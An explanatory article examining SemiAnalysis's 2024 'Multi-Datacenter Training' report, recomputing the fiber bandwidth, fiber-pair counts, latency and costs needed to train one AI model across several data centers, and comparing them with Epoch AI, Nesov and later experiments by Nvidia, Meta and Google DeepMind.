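# SemiAnalysis's 2024 estimates of the fiber capacity needed to train one AI model across several data centers

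## The 2024 report and the technology behind it

Companies train large AI models on clusters of tens of thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which exchange results every few seconds over high-speed networks. Most of these clusters have been on a single site. On 4 September 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis published *Multi-Datacenter Training*, by Dylan Patel, Daniel Nishball and Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros. The report argued that the largest training runs were about to outgrow single sites and estimated how much data the fiber between sites would need to carry.

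The argument starts from power, permits and construction time. In June 2024, Patel and Nishball calculated in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs need about 150 megawatts (MW). Each GPU draws 700 watts, the rest of its server adds about 575 watts per GPU, and storage, switches and optics add roughly another tenth. No data center building then had enough spare capacity for that, so a "100,000-GPU cluster" generally meant several buildings on one campus. By September, companies were preparing clusters of more than 300,000 GPUs for 2025, which would need about 450 MW at the same power per GPU. Patel and colleagues described a large Google training campus that had close to 300 MW and was due to reach 500 MW the next year. One more round of growth would exceed the capacity of even a site like that. They wrote that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans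 to train across several campuses.

Two weeks earlier, Sevilla and colleagues (2024) had also named power as the constraint likely to limit AI scaling first, ahead of chip manufacturing, in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They expected training runs about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's to be possible by 2030, and thought that going further would require, among other things, high-bandwidth networks between distant data centers. In a later article, *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI disagreed with what it described as still the conventional wisdom, that large training runs need one contiguous site.

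*Multi-Datacenter Training* is free to read up to the heading "How OpenAI and Microsoft Plan to Beat Google", where a paywall begins. The free part compares Google's campuses with Microsoft's, explains training methods and optical networks, and gives bandwidth estimates of about 5 petabits per second (Pbps) between campuses in a region and 1 Pbps between regions. It also states that Microsoft and OpenAI planned to connect very large campuses and train across the country, but it gives no routes or capacities for particular links. Only subscribers can read the detailed account of what the two companies were building and the authors' picks of telecom companies that stood to gain.

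### SemiAnalysis as a source

SemiAnalysis publishes a newsletter with more than 318,000 subscribers, sells data models to institutions and works as a consultant. It considers the public record on chips and AI "thin" and offers its own research to fill the gap. For its *Datacenter Industry Model*, analysts track more than 5,000 facilities through permits, property records, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images. Cloud companies, chip makers and investors buy the model separately from the newsletter, so a subscription that covers *Multi-Datacenter Training* does not include the site-by-site data behind its power figures.

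The firm also has a commercial stake in the subject. Its clients include many of the world's largest hedge funds, which would want to know early how much optical equipment the cloud companies will buy. In *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* (2026), a profile for The Information, Abram Brown described Patel as a hybrid of media, tech and investing. SemiAnalysis' current compliance policies require staff to get approval before every trade and restrict trading in hundreds of semiconductor and AI securities. A supervisory analyst reviews the firm's research for institutional investors before publication, but does not review the newsletter, where *Multi-Datacenter Training* appeared.

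None of this makes the figures wrong, but some are much easier for an outsider to test than others. Anyone can recompute the travel time of light through glass, and satellite images show whether a building exists. Epoch AI keeps a public hub of large data centers, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* groups with SemiAnalysis' commercial model as a similar effort. What a company intends to build, or how many of its chips work on training, is much harder to check. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI made the general point, reported by TechSpot, that insiders have a lot of proprietary data while many other people have none. Patel and colleagues offered the 5 Pbps and 1 Pbps estimates as reasonable assumptions about the near future and published no measurements to support them.

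### One synchronous training step

To see why the links matter, it helps to follow a single step of training. A language model consists of parameters, billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. In synchronous training, all copies of the model exchange results and update together after every step:

1. The training software splits a batch of text, often millions of word fragments, and gives each copy of the model a different share. This is data parallelism.
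2. Each copy processes its share and computes a gradient, the set of numbers saying how each parameter should change.
3. The copies combine their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, which returns the same average to every copy.
4. Every copy applies that average to its parameters, and the next batch begins.

Suppose four copies of the model compute gradients of 1, 3, 2 and 6 for one parameter. The all-reduce returns the average, 3, to every copy, and each copy shifts the parameter by the same small multiple of 3. If the copies' shares of the batch are equal in size, this average is also the gradient for the whole batch, so the copies learn what a single machine would have learned from all the data, apart from rounding differences. This equivalence is a large part of the method's appeal. Patel and colleagues wrote that GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all used the method, although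 they expected a shift back to asynchronous training, in which copies send updates without waiting for one another.

A large model does not fit on one GPU, so each copy is split across many. Patel and Nishball put the parameters and associated training data of a model like GPT-4 at up to 10.8 terabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. GPUs that share the work of a single layer exchange data several times per layer and need the fastest connections, so engineers keep them inside one server. GPUs that hold successive layers pass results along within one well-connected group of machines. Data parallelism needs less communication than either of these arrangements, so labs use it over the slower links between groups. In a training run over several campuses, the long-distance fiber would therefore mainly carry gradients.

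The link between campuses does not need to carry a separate gradient for every copy of the model. In the arrangement Patel and Nishball described, the GPUs in each group first add up their gradients locally, which leaves each GPU with the group's total for one slice of the parameters. Matching GPUs in different groups then exchange and add their slices over the slower network. Finally, the GPUs within each group share their slices to reassemble the full result. A larger model increases the size of the gradient that a campus must exchange with other campuses, but adding more copies to the campus does not.

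*How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a Google DeepMind guide by Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025), explains that computing can also continue during the exchange, because a copy can start sending the gradients of some layers while it is still computing those of others. The network slows training only if the exchange takes longer than the computation it overlaps with. A bigger batch lengthens the computation without changing the volume of gradients, so it makes a slow link easier to tolerate, up to the point where bigger batches stop improving the model. For groups of Google's TPU v5p chips, Austin and colleagues put the minimum batch at roughly 71,000 word fragments per group per step, which is small compared with batches of millions. But that figure assumes 200 gigabits per second (Gbps) out of each four-chip host, or about 450 terabits per second (Tbps) for a full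 group of 8,960 chips, which is much harder to provide between cities than between neighboring halls.

Overlap cannot remove the wait for the last participant. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the public internet, describes synchronous training as a sequence of global barriers, where every copy must hold identical parameters before any copy can continue. If 99,999 GPUs finish their part in 2 seconds and one takes 2.2, the step takes 2.2 seconds. Patel and colleagues gave a case from ByteDance, where a growing number of slightly slow chips cut the share of theoretical computing power in use from 40% to 30%. They noted that the same loss on a million GPUs would equal leaving 250,000 of them idle.

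Later evidence from ByteDance also suggests that slow workers are a large problem, but it points to other causes. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined 3,079 training jobs from the first five months of 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how fast each would have run if all its workers had kept pace. They found that 42.5% of the jobs lost at least a tenth of their speed to slow workers. Faulty machines were seldom the cause. More often, some workers had more to do because the layers or the lengths of the texts were unevenly divided, or the software had paused to clear its memory. Most slow jobs were about equally slow at every step. This weakens one argument in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, that exchanging updates less often would help because slow spells usually pass within a few steps, since a worker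 that is always slow delays even infrequent exchanges. However, ByteDance's machines shared a network with ample capacity, so the study provides little evidence about slow links over long distances.

A slow link delays training just as a slow chip does, because no copy of the model can update until the last gradients arrive. In *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, Shah and Blier (2026) cite the SemiAnalysis report for the limits set by power and permits, then simulate training across nine cities on several continents. With synchronous training, the GPUs were idle about 80% of the time. Both authors work for the DoubleZero Foundation, which promotes a network of the kind they model. That network has much less bandwidth than the dedicated links SemiAnalysis had in mind, so the result illustrates how slow links delay training but is not a forecast for Microsoft or Google.

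Adding chips does not solve the problem. Patel and colleagues cited Amdahl's law, under which *N* times as many chips make the whole job at most 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times faster if a share *s* of the work cannot be spread over more chips. With 5% of the time lost to waiting, no number of chips can make training more than 20 times faster.

### Bandwidth, latency and fiber

Adding fiber increases a link's bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second, but doesn't reduce its latency, the delay before the data arrives. Shah and Blier use the example of a model with a trillion parameters and a gradient of one byte for each, which is 8 terabits of data. A 1 Tbps link needs 8 seconds to send it and a 10 Tbps link needs 0.8 seconds. On a link from the east coast of the United States to the west coast, the first bit arrives after about 22 milliseconds at either bandwidth. Light travels about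 208,000 km per second in glass, and Patel and colleagues calculate that the round trip takes 43.2 milliseconds before any equipment adds to it.

They thought this delay would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. The difficulty depends on how long a step lasts and how often data must cross the country during it. If a step takes 2 seconds, as Patel and Nishball had assumed in an example, one round trip takes up about 2% of the step, which seems bearable for two campuses. But the common ring form of all-reduce passes partial sums from site to site, so the delays add up as more sites join.

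Unlike delay, bandwidth can be improved by spending more money. The basic unit is the fiber pair, two strands of glass that carry traffic in opposite directions. Inside a data center, an 800 Gbps connection often uses eight pairs at 100 Gbps each. Telecom engineers send far more data over one pair. They vary the phase of the light as well as its strength and use both of its polarizations, so each pulse can take 256 distinct forms and carry 8 bits, compared with 2 for the usual data center signal. They also send many colors of light down the same fiber, each carrying its own data, a technique called dense wavelength-division multiplexing (DWDM). Patel and colleagues described a system with 152 colors. At 800 Gbps per color, one pair would carry 121.6 Tbps. Typical installations at the time aimed for 20 to 60 Tbps.

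On land, fiber costs little compared with permits and digging, so a route with 1,000 fiber pairs costs only slightly more than one with 200. Patel and colleagues therefore expected bandwidth to be a constraint only while companies wait for new routes, and latency to be a lasting one. Using the fiber still costs more over longer distances. On routes shorter than about 50 km, an operator can plug suitable optical modules directly into ordinary network switches at both ends. Longer routes need an amplifier every 60 to 100 km, and some routes of thousands of kilometers also need stations that convert the optical signal to an electrical one and retransmit it.

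SemiAnalysis sorted connections into classes by distance and proposed hierarchical synchronization, in which nearby machines exchange updates often and distant machines less often. Buildings within a campus are less than 1 km apart, so a signal in fiber makes the round trip in at most about 10 microseconds. Campuses within a region are less than 100 km apart, which allows plenty of bandwidth and a round trip of up to about 1 millisecond. Between regions, the delay is tens of milliseconds, and machines would exchange updates least often. The sites can differ in size. A campus with 75,000 GPUs could take about three quarters as much data per step as one with 100,000, and the software would weight its results accordingly. The 100 km boundary reflects cost and convenience more than a physical limit on synchronous training, since SemiAnalysis itself reported that Google was already training synchronously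 across several campuses in a region.

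## Calculations of bandwidth, fiber pairs and distance

Patel and colleagues supported their bandwidth estimates by calculating how long it would take to send a model's parameters between campuses in a region. They expected models trained across campuses and regions to have on the order of 100 trillion parameters. At 4 bytes each, these come to 400 terabytes, or 3.2 petabits, which a link of 5 Pbps, their figure for campuses within a region, would send in 0.64 seconds. They thought this was very good compared with the time the chips would spend computing between exchanges, and concluded that the link would not be a major bottleneck.

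The free part of Patel and Nishball's report does not repeat the calculation for the 1 Pbps they assumed between regions. Sending the same data takes 3.2 seconds at that bandwidth and about 10.7 seconds at 300 Tbps. Both times are longer than the 2-second step they used as an example, so chips in different regions would be idle much of the time if they exchanged everything after every step. This is one reason to synchronize distant sites less often.

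Patel and colleagues calculated the 0.64 seconds from an assumed bandwidth, rather than working out how much bandwidth a given model would require. The time also depends on their choice of 4 bytes per weight. They described sites exchanging weights (the current values of the parameters) and expected the servers that keep the master copy to store each weight in 32 bits. Sites that exchange gradients in 16 bits, a common format, would need half the time.

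### From one transfer to a full exchange

An all-reduce can move more data than a single transfer of the model. In the ring form, each of *N* sites cuts its gradient into *N* pieces. The sites pass the pieces around the ring once to add them up, and again to give every site the totals. *SDR-RDMA* (Khalilov, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a study of long-distance links by researchers at ETH Zurich, Nvidia and Microsoft, counts 2*N* − 2 stages, each of which depends on the one before. Each site sends one piece per stage, so it sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the gradient. For two sites that is one gradient, so the time at 5 Pbps is still 0.64 seconds. For four sites it is one and a half gradients, which takes 0.96 seconds at 5 Pbps and 4.8 seconds at 1 Pbps. As the number of sites grows, the amount each site sends approaches two gradients.

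A simple ring uses only one direction of each fiber pair. Epoch AI assumed a ring that sends half the data clockwise and half counterclockwise, which removes most of the extra time by reducing the load in each direction to slightly less than one gradient.

Overlapping the exchange with computation hides part of the remaining time, and how much it hides depends on when the gradients are ready. A site usually processes its share of the batch in smaller portions and adds up the gradients as it goes. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) models training across data centers. In its model, the exchange for a group of layers can start only after the last portion has passed through them, when most of the step is over. The layers that finish last are also the ones the next step uses first.

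Overlapping computation and data transfer also helps little once the transfer takes much longer than the computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama, whose copies combined their gradients about every 6.2 seconds. If each transfer took 60 seconds, training would take roughly ten times as long. Perfect overlap would save only about 6 of the 66 seconds per step.

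### Fiber pairs and the cost of a route

The free part of *Multi-Datacenter Training* gives capacities for a single fiber pair but not the number of pairs a link would need. The counts below are its bandwidth estimates divided by those capacities and rounded up, on the assumption that a link needs its full bandwidth in each direction.

| Capacity of one pair | Pairs for 5 Pbps | Pairs for 1 Pbps |
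|---|---|---|
| 20 Tbps (low end of typical installations in 2024) | 250 | 50 |
| 25.6 Tbps (64 colors at 400 Gbps) | 196 | 40 |
| 60 Tbps (high end of typical installations in 2024) | 84 | 17 |
| 121.6 Tbps (152 colors at 800 Gbps) | 42 | 9 |

The 25.6 Tbps row is for the simplest equipment, optical modules plugged directly into network switches. This equipment is better suited to linking campuses in the same region than to a route across the country.

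Working links have since reached the upper part of the typical range. Deaton, a vice president at the research network Internet2, described a link for AI research that carries 57.6 Tbps on one pair over 300 km. At that rate, 5 Pbps takes 87 pairs. Individual colors have also become faster. IEEE Techblog's *Lumen and Ciena Transmit 1.2 Tbps Wavelength Service Across 3,050 Kilometers* (2025) also mentions that AT&T had sent 1.6 Tbps on one color over 296 km. But faster colors take up more spectrum, so fewer fit in a fiber and the fiber's total capacity rises by much less.

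The 121.6 Tbps figure looks optimistic for ordinary equipment. Standard fiber can carry at most about 100 Tbps in the two bands that commercial systems use, according to Yang Chao, an engineer quoted in Zhou's *我国团队创造世界最大单纤双向实时光传输容量纪录* (2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Researchers have exceeded that limit by adding bands. A team from the Japanese company NTT used three bands to send more than 100 Tbps over 2,000 km on a testbed, according to OFC's *Researchers send 100 Tb/s of data over 2,000 km* (2026). NICT's *World Record* (2026) describes a five-band transmission of 450 Tbps over 39 km of installed fiber in London. At that rate, a dozen pairs would carry 5 Pbps. But the team calculated the rate from recorded signals, assuming ideal error correction, and no one sells such a system yet.

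Even the highest count in the table fits in one modern cable. Nokia's *Scale-across networking*, a 2026 article by a company that sells optical equipment, reports that cables with 288 pairs were common in the past and that cables with up to 3,456 are increasingly common. According to the article, capacity is also limited by the small huts that house amplifiers along a route, because they have little space or power and every lit fiber needs its own amplifiers. Nokia's new equipment handles 160 pairs per rack, so a long route with 196 pairs would need two racks in every hut.

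Patel and colleagues claim that 1,000 fiber pairs cost only slightly more than 200. A rough calculation from unit costs that Epoch AI collected suggests the difference is larger. Underground installation costs a median of $53,314 per km, and each pair adds about $57 per km. A route with 200 pairs therefore costs about $64,700 per km, and one with 1,000 pairs costs about $110,300, or 70% more. At the lowest cable price Epoch AI cites, the difference is still about a third. Even so, five times the fiber costs less than twice as much, which is a good reason for a company to lay more than it needs.

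The argument applies only to the fiber itself, and only on land. Each color needs an optical module at each end, so a 5 Pbps link at 400 Gbps per color needs 25,000 modules regardless of what the trench cost. Undersea cables often have only 8 to 12 pairs, because each additional pair makes the cable more expensive to build and deploy. The transatlantic cable MAREA carries 200 Tbps, a fifth of the bandwidth Patel and colleagues assumed between two regions.

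### Estimates by Epoch AI and Vladimir Nesov

In 2025, Epoch AI worked in the opposite order, choosing a training run first and then working out the network. It imagined data centers next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect them into a 10-gigawatt cluster of about 3.7 million GPUs. The cluster would spend 100 days training a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens (word fragments).

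The required bandwidth depends on the length of a training step. Epoch AI assumed batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which gives about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. It wanted the gradient exchange to add no more than 5% to each step, even without any overlap with computation, so the exchange had to finish within about 250 milliseconds. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits. A 6 Pbps link sends it in 190 milliseconds, and the trip around the ring adds 24 milliseconds. Epoch AI rounds the total to about 220 milliseconds.

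A bandwidth of 6 Pbps requires about 120 fiber pairs if each pair carries 64 wavelengths of 800 Gbps. Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for installed fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion cost of building the data centers, excluding GPUs.

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out optical modules, and the design needs about 345,000 of them (7,500 colors, two ends, 23 links). Every $1,000 in the price of a module would add $345 million. The total also excludes amplifiers, which Epoch AI estimated in a note would add only $2.4 million to $4.8 million, at $500 to $1,000 per km. If that price covers only one fiber pair, amplifiers for 120 pairs would cost $290 million to $580 million. The network could therefore easily cost several times $410 million. But even modules at $10,000 each would add less than 2% to the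 combined cost of the buildings and the GPU racks, so the conclusion that the network is affordable still holds.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, estimated a much lower bandwidth of about 300 Tbps. He began with Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and training steps of about 6 seconds. Sending its gradient at 4 bytes per parameter within one second takes about 12 Tbps. He then considered a system of 500,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs, which might train a model about nine times larger, with 3.5 trillion parameters, in steps about 2.5 times shorter. This would require roughly 20 times the bandwidth.

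| | Patel and colleagues, within a region | Epoch AI | Nesov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 trillion | 72 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| Bytes per parameter | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Data per exchange | 3.2 petabits | 1.15 petabits | 0.11 petabits |
| Length of a step | not given | 4.8 s | about 2.4 s |
| Time to send the data | 0.64 s | 0.19 s | about 0.4 s |
| Bandwidth | 5 Pbps | 6 Pbps | 0.3 Pbps |

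All three estimates use the same formula: bandwidth is the data per exchange divided by the time available to send it. Epoch AI's design needs 20 times as much bandwidth as Nesov's because it sends ten times as much data in half the time. Patel and colleagues' 5 Pbps is close to Epoch AI's 6 Pbps partly by coincidence, because they had nearly three times as much data but allowed more than three times as long to send it. Sending their 3.2 petabits in Epoch AI's 0.19 seconds would take about 17 Pbps. If Epoch AI had instead let the transfer take a sixth of a step, as Nesov did, it would have needed 1.4 Pbps.

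The assumption I would most want to check is missing from the table, namely the size of the batch.

Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from smaller experiments on how large a batch can usefully be. DeepSeek-V3, a smaller model trained on less data, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, the same 100-day run would have a step every 0.27 seconds, and a 220-millisecond exchange would take up most of that time.

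### Latency as the long-run limit

In Patel and colleagues' example, bandwidth matters far more than latency, which does not fit the claim that latency will be the lasting limit. The coast-to-coast round trip takes 43.2 milliseconds, about a fifteenth of the 0.64-second transfer. At the 1 Pbps they assumed between regions, the transfer takes 74 times as long as the round trip.

Two Google engineers with experience of such training agree that bandwidth matters more than delay. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Jeff Dean said that a step for a large model usually takes at least a few seconds, so a delay of 50 milliseconds does not matter much. Noam Shazeer added that what matters is "just the bandwidth". In Chen and colleagues' simulation of Llama 3 405B on two sites, delays between 4 and 128 milliseconds also had little effect, and bandwidth was the main bottleneck.

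The claim is more convincing about the distant future. One cable with 3,456 fiber pairs at 25.6 Tbps each could carry 88 Pbps, enough to send 3.2 petabits in less time than the 43-millisecond round trip between the coasts. More fiber would then bring little benefit, because latency would account for more of the delay than transmission time. But the round trip would still take only about 1% of a training step that lasts several seconds.

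Latency would matter more if training steps were shorter. In Epoch AI's design, the 24 milliseconds of travel time alone would exceed the 5% allowance if steps took less than about 0.48 seconds, which corresponds to batches of 110 million tokens. Adding fiber could not then bring the delay within the allowance unless communication overlapped with computation. Whether latency seriously limits synchronous training therefore depends largely on how big batches can get.

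Latency also matters more when a model is split in a way that requires chips to exchange data often, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026), a survey of the networks behind language models. If chips on opposite coasts shared the work of every layer in a 100-layer model and exchanged data four times per layer, the 400 one-way delays would add up to 8.6 seconds for each portion of the batch.

Giving each site a different set of layers requires fewer exchanges, but the exchanges still depend on one another. Chen and colleagues showed that under a common schedule, more delays add up as the number of portions in the batch grows. A ring all-reduce is less sensitive to delay. With 23 sites it has 44 stages, but neighboring sites in Epoch AI's design average only about 200 km apart, so the delays would total less than 50 milliseconds even in a simple ring.

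Long delays can also reduce the bandwidth a link delivers. Prasanna (2026), in *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?*, modeled a 400 Gbps connection with a round trip of 56 milliseconds, which has about 311,000 packets in flight. Many network cards for AI clusters resend nearly everything in flight when one packet is lost. In the model, if one packet in 100,000 is lost, only 24% of the capacity carries new data. Prasanna works for a network operator and presents this as a rough model without measurements.

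The problem nearly disappears on private fiber with low loss rates. Khalilov and colleagues cite rates as low as one in 100 million on Microsoft's private optical networks. By Prasanna's formula, more than 99% of the capacity remains usable at that rate. For less reliable links, Khalilov and colleagues propose sending extra data with the original so the receiver can repair losses without waiting another round trip.

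Hollow-core fiber reduces delay by guiding light through air instead of glass. Global Times' *China completes world’s 1st 1,000-km bidirectional transmission test with hollow-core fiber* (2026) describes a test in which the fiber carried 64 Tbps each way over 1,000 km. The signal took 3.43 milliseconds to cover that distance, compared with 4.8 in ordinary fiber. Hollow-core fiber would shorten the coast-to-coast round trip from 43 to about 31 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum would take 30, so almost no further improvement is possible. Nokia still considers this fiber relatively expensive and early in its commercial development.

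### Limits of the calculations

Nokia also writes that synchronous training can limit the distance between data centers to hundreds of kilometers, while Epoch AI considers thousands feasible. Calculations of bandwidth and distance cannot settle this disagreement, because they assume that every link runs at its full rate and that the software sends each gradient as soon as it is ready. Only experiments can measure how much time real systems lose to delays. A petabit link consists of thousands of channels, and an exchange ends only when the slowest has finished. Prasanna calculates that a delay affecting one data stream in 100 will hold up 47% of exchanges split over 64 streams. With thousands of streams, it would hold up nearly all of them.

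The models with 72 trillion and 100 trillion parameters are hypothetical, so the calculations don't show what companies will train. A lab that trained a model a tenth the size would need a tenth of the bandwidth for the same transfer time. A cable's capacity is only an upper bound on what training can use, since its owner may leave most of the fiber pairs unlit or fill them with other traffic.

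## Experiments on training over long distances

Labs trained the frontier models of 2024 synchronously, and Patel and colleagues expected distance, slow chips and failures to make this harder as clusters grew. Because all the copies of the model depend on one another, if one GPU in 100,000 breaks, all 100,000 normally have to return to the last saved version and repeat the work since then. Better software can limit the interruption to a few machines, but Patel and colleagues wrote that labs had effectively stopped publishing their methods for this. They expected hierarchical synchronization to spread in the near term and thought asynchronous training might follow.

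With invented batch sizes, their example of hierarchical synchronization between campuses of 100,000 and 75,000 GPUs works like this:

1. Both campuses start from the same parameters. The larger one processes 4 million tokens per step and the smaller one 3 million, so they finish at about the same time.
2. Each campus trains synchronously on its own for several steps. Their parameters drift apart, because they train on different text.
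3. The campuses exchange parameters and average them, with a weight of 4/7 for the larger campus and 3/7 for the smaller one. If a parameter has reached 1.07 at the larger campus and 1.14 at the smaller one, both continue from 1.10.
4. Campuses in different regions average their parameters in the same way, but after more steps.

This reduces traffic and waiting time, but the process is no longer equivalent to training on a single machine, because each campus computes its gradients without the other's latest changes.

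Asynchronous parameter servers, which Google described in 2012 as part of its DistBelief system, eliminate the waiting. A group of servers holds the master copy of the parameters. Each copy of the model trains for a few steps, sends its changes to the servers and collects the current master parameters, which by then include changes from other copies. Fast copies do this more often than slow ones, and a broken copy doesn't delay the others. Patel and colleagues suggested arranging the servers in tiers. Copies would exchange data often with a nearby server, which would pass combined updates to higher tiers.

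The weakness is that updates go stale, because by the time a slow copy sends its changes, the master parameters may be far from the ones it started with. Labs had returned to synchronous training because newer kinds of models did not learn reliably with parameter servers. Patel and colleagues expected OpenAI to overcome this with better optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes), but the free part of their report cites no experiment to support that.

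Patel and colleagues were more cautious about merging copies of a model that have trained separately for a long time. They acknowledged that this was still an unsolved problem for models the size of GPT-3 or GPT-4. Researchers at Meta had tried it with Branch-Train-Merge, which trains copies of one model on different parts of the data and then combines them.

Patel and colleagues also saw a risk for Google, which had already trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centers. Google's MegaScaler software spreads synchronous training over several campuses in a region and relies on every copy of the model exchanging data with all the others. They thought this could become "a crutch" if the industry moved to asynchronous training, because Google might have to rewrite MegaScaler or start again. They added that Google could obviously do so and had designed Pathways, the underlying system, with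 asynchronous work in mind.

### Tests of synchronous training

Nvidia has since tested synchronous training over a distance about ten times the width of a region. Its article on a 2025 release of its NeMo training software describes training Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs divided equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. (The article also lists 375 servers of eight GPUs, which would make 3,000.) The divided system trained at just over 96% of the speed of the same number of GPUs in Chicago alone, and the share of theoretical computing power in use was 49%, compared with 51% in Chicago alone.

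The sites used a hierarchical all-reduce, which adds up the gradients within each site before exchanging the totals between sites. The sites still exchange gradients after every step, so this is not hierarchical synchronization, despite the similar name. Nvidia's software also cut the transfers into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were computing.

The round trip took 21 milliseconds, more than twice the 9.6 that light needs to travel 1,000 km of glass and back, so the cable route was probably much longer than the straight line. This delay reduced training speed by less than 4%, which supports Dean and Shazeer's view that latency is bearable. The test is much less informative about bandwidth, because Nvidia, which sells both the GPUs and networking equipment, did not give the capacity of the link or the length of a step. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient would be about 5.4 terabits,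 so a link of a few terabits per second could have been enough if steps took several seconds.

Meta has trained on many more GPUs, but over shorter distances. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company used 16,000 GPUs in one building for Llama 3 and more than 100,000 in several buildings for Llama 4. Each building held complete copies of the model, and about 11% of all traffic crossed between buildings. The links between buildings had between an eighth and a third of the capacity that the machines could have filled. 99% of messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds, so the buildings were close to each other.

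To prepare for longer distances, Li and colleagues built a testbed from clusters of H100 GPUs, with spools of up to 500 km of fiber between them. They used the long spools to time individual transfers. In the training tests they varied the bandwidth instead, so those tests don't show how fast a model trains over 500 km. On the testbed, they reduced the bandwidth by switching off links, leaving 4 of 48 at the tightest setting, 1:16. There they used 128 GPUs to train a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. They also trained a dense model, which uses all its 17 billion parameters for every token, on a separate cluster of 64 H100s where software limited the bandwidth.

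Li and colleagues compared data parallelism between the clusters with pipeline parallelism, in which each cluster holds different layers and the clusters exchange intermediate results.

For the dense model, data parallelism and pipeline parallelism were about equally fast when bandwidth was plentiful, but data parallelism was 28% faster at 1:16. For the mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster at 1:16. Adding experts adds parameters, which enlarges the gradients that data parallelism sends, but the intermediate results that a pipeline sends for each token stay the same size. Batch size also matters because a pipeline sends data for every portion of the batch. When Li and colleagues cut the dense model's batch to less than half its original size, pipeline parallelism became faster.

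A poor choice of settings can slow training considerably. With little bandwidth, the best configuration Li and colleagues found trained the mixture-of-experts model 2.19 times as fast as the one Meta's engineers had tuned by hand for production. Their results also qualify those of Chen and colleagues, who concluded that pipeline parallelism is often the better choice between data centers. Chen and colleagues cut training time by up to a third with schedules designed for slow links.

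The choice affects the petabit estimates, which all assume that sites exchange gradients or parameters. Suppose a model with 100 trillion parameters represents each token by 20,000 numbers of 2 bytes. If two sites each held half of its layers, each would send the other about 20 terabits for a batch of 63 million tokens, compared with 3.2 petabits for the parameters. Schedules that cross the link many times per batch would multiply that amount, and Meta's production schedule would cross it hundreds of times. Even so, a very large mixture-of-experts model might need much less bandwidth than estimates based on its parameter count.

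Li and colleagues also simulated 100,000 GPUs training a dense model, using records from Meta's production runs. Raising the delay on each link from 50 to 1,000 microseconds (about 200 km of fiber) made steps 7% longer with data parallelism and 10% longer with a pipeline. When the network also lost 0.02% of its packets, the same increase in delay made steps 30% longer with data parallelism and 93% longer with a pipeline. In a smaller simulation, long delays slowed data parallelism badly when 1,024 GPUs passed gradients around a single ring, because each piece was so small that the delay outweighed the time spent sending it. Nvidia's good result over 1,000 km therefore probably depended on a link that lost few packets and on its hierarchical all-reduce.

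All the methods Li and colleagues tested give the same result as training on one cluster, apart from rounding. They did not want to make the model harder for Meta's researchers to optimize and debug, and will consider asynchronous methods "once they become production ready". Meta had not switched to asynchronous training twenty months after SemiAnalysis described a shift back to it.

### Exchanging updates less often

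Researchers at Google DeepMind had already shown that small models can train with very little communication. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained language models on eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than in synchronous training, and the models performed equally well. In this form of hierarchical synchronization, each group trains alone for many steps, and then the groups average their changes to the model. A second optimizer applies this average with momentum, so it also carries over part of the earlier changes. This produced much better models than averaging the parameters.

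In this version, each group still sent the whole model in one burst, so the links needed high peak bandwidth. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), also led by Arthur Douillard, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. This lowers the peak bandwidth, but the groups still have to keep pace with one another.

The next version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), removed that requirement by returning to parameter servers. These are ordinary processors that hold the master copy. At each step, they collect one of 24 fragments from the groups, combine the versions that have arrived and send back the result while the groups continue training. Groups that process more tokens or use larger batches count for more. If both campuses in SemiAnalysis' example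 completed the same number of steps, the smaller one would have 56% of the larger one's weight, instead of 75%.

Some waiting turned out to be useful. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on eight groups of chips that ran at different speeds, and varied how long the servers waited:

| | Wait for all eight groups | Continue after one group | Continue after one group and a short grace period |
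|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on useful work | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Average score on text tests | 54.4 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| Average score on image tests | 37.6 | 25.7 | 37.0 |

Without the grace period, the servers usually merged changes from one group at a time, and the model was clearly worse. Patel and colleagues had warned that a naive version of the method could have this kind of problem.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters with the grace period and found no consistent loss of quality compared with synchronous training. Individual scores varied a lot. After further training, a model with 5 billion parameters scored 18.6 on a knowledge test, while its synchronous counterpart scored 21.4. In mathematics, the model trained with the grace period scored higher, at 35.4 compared with 23.8.

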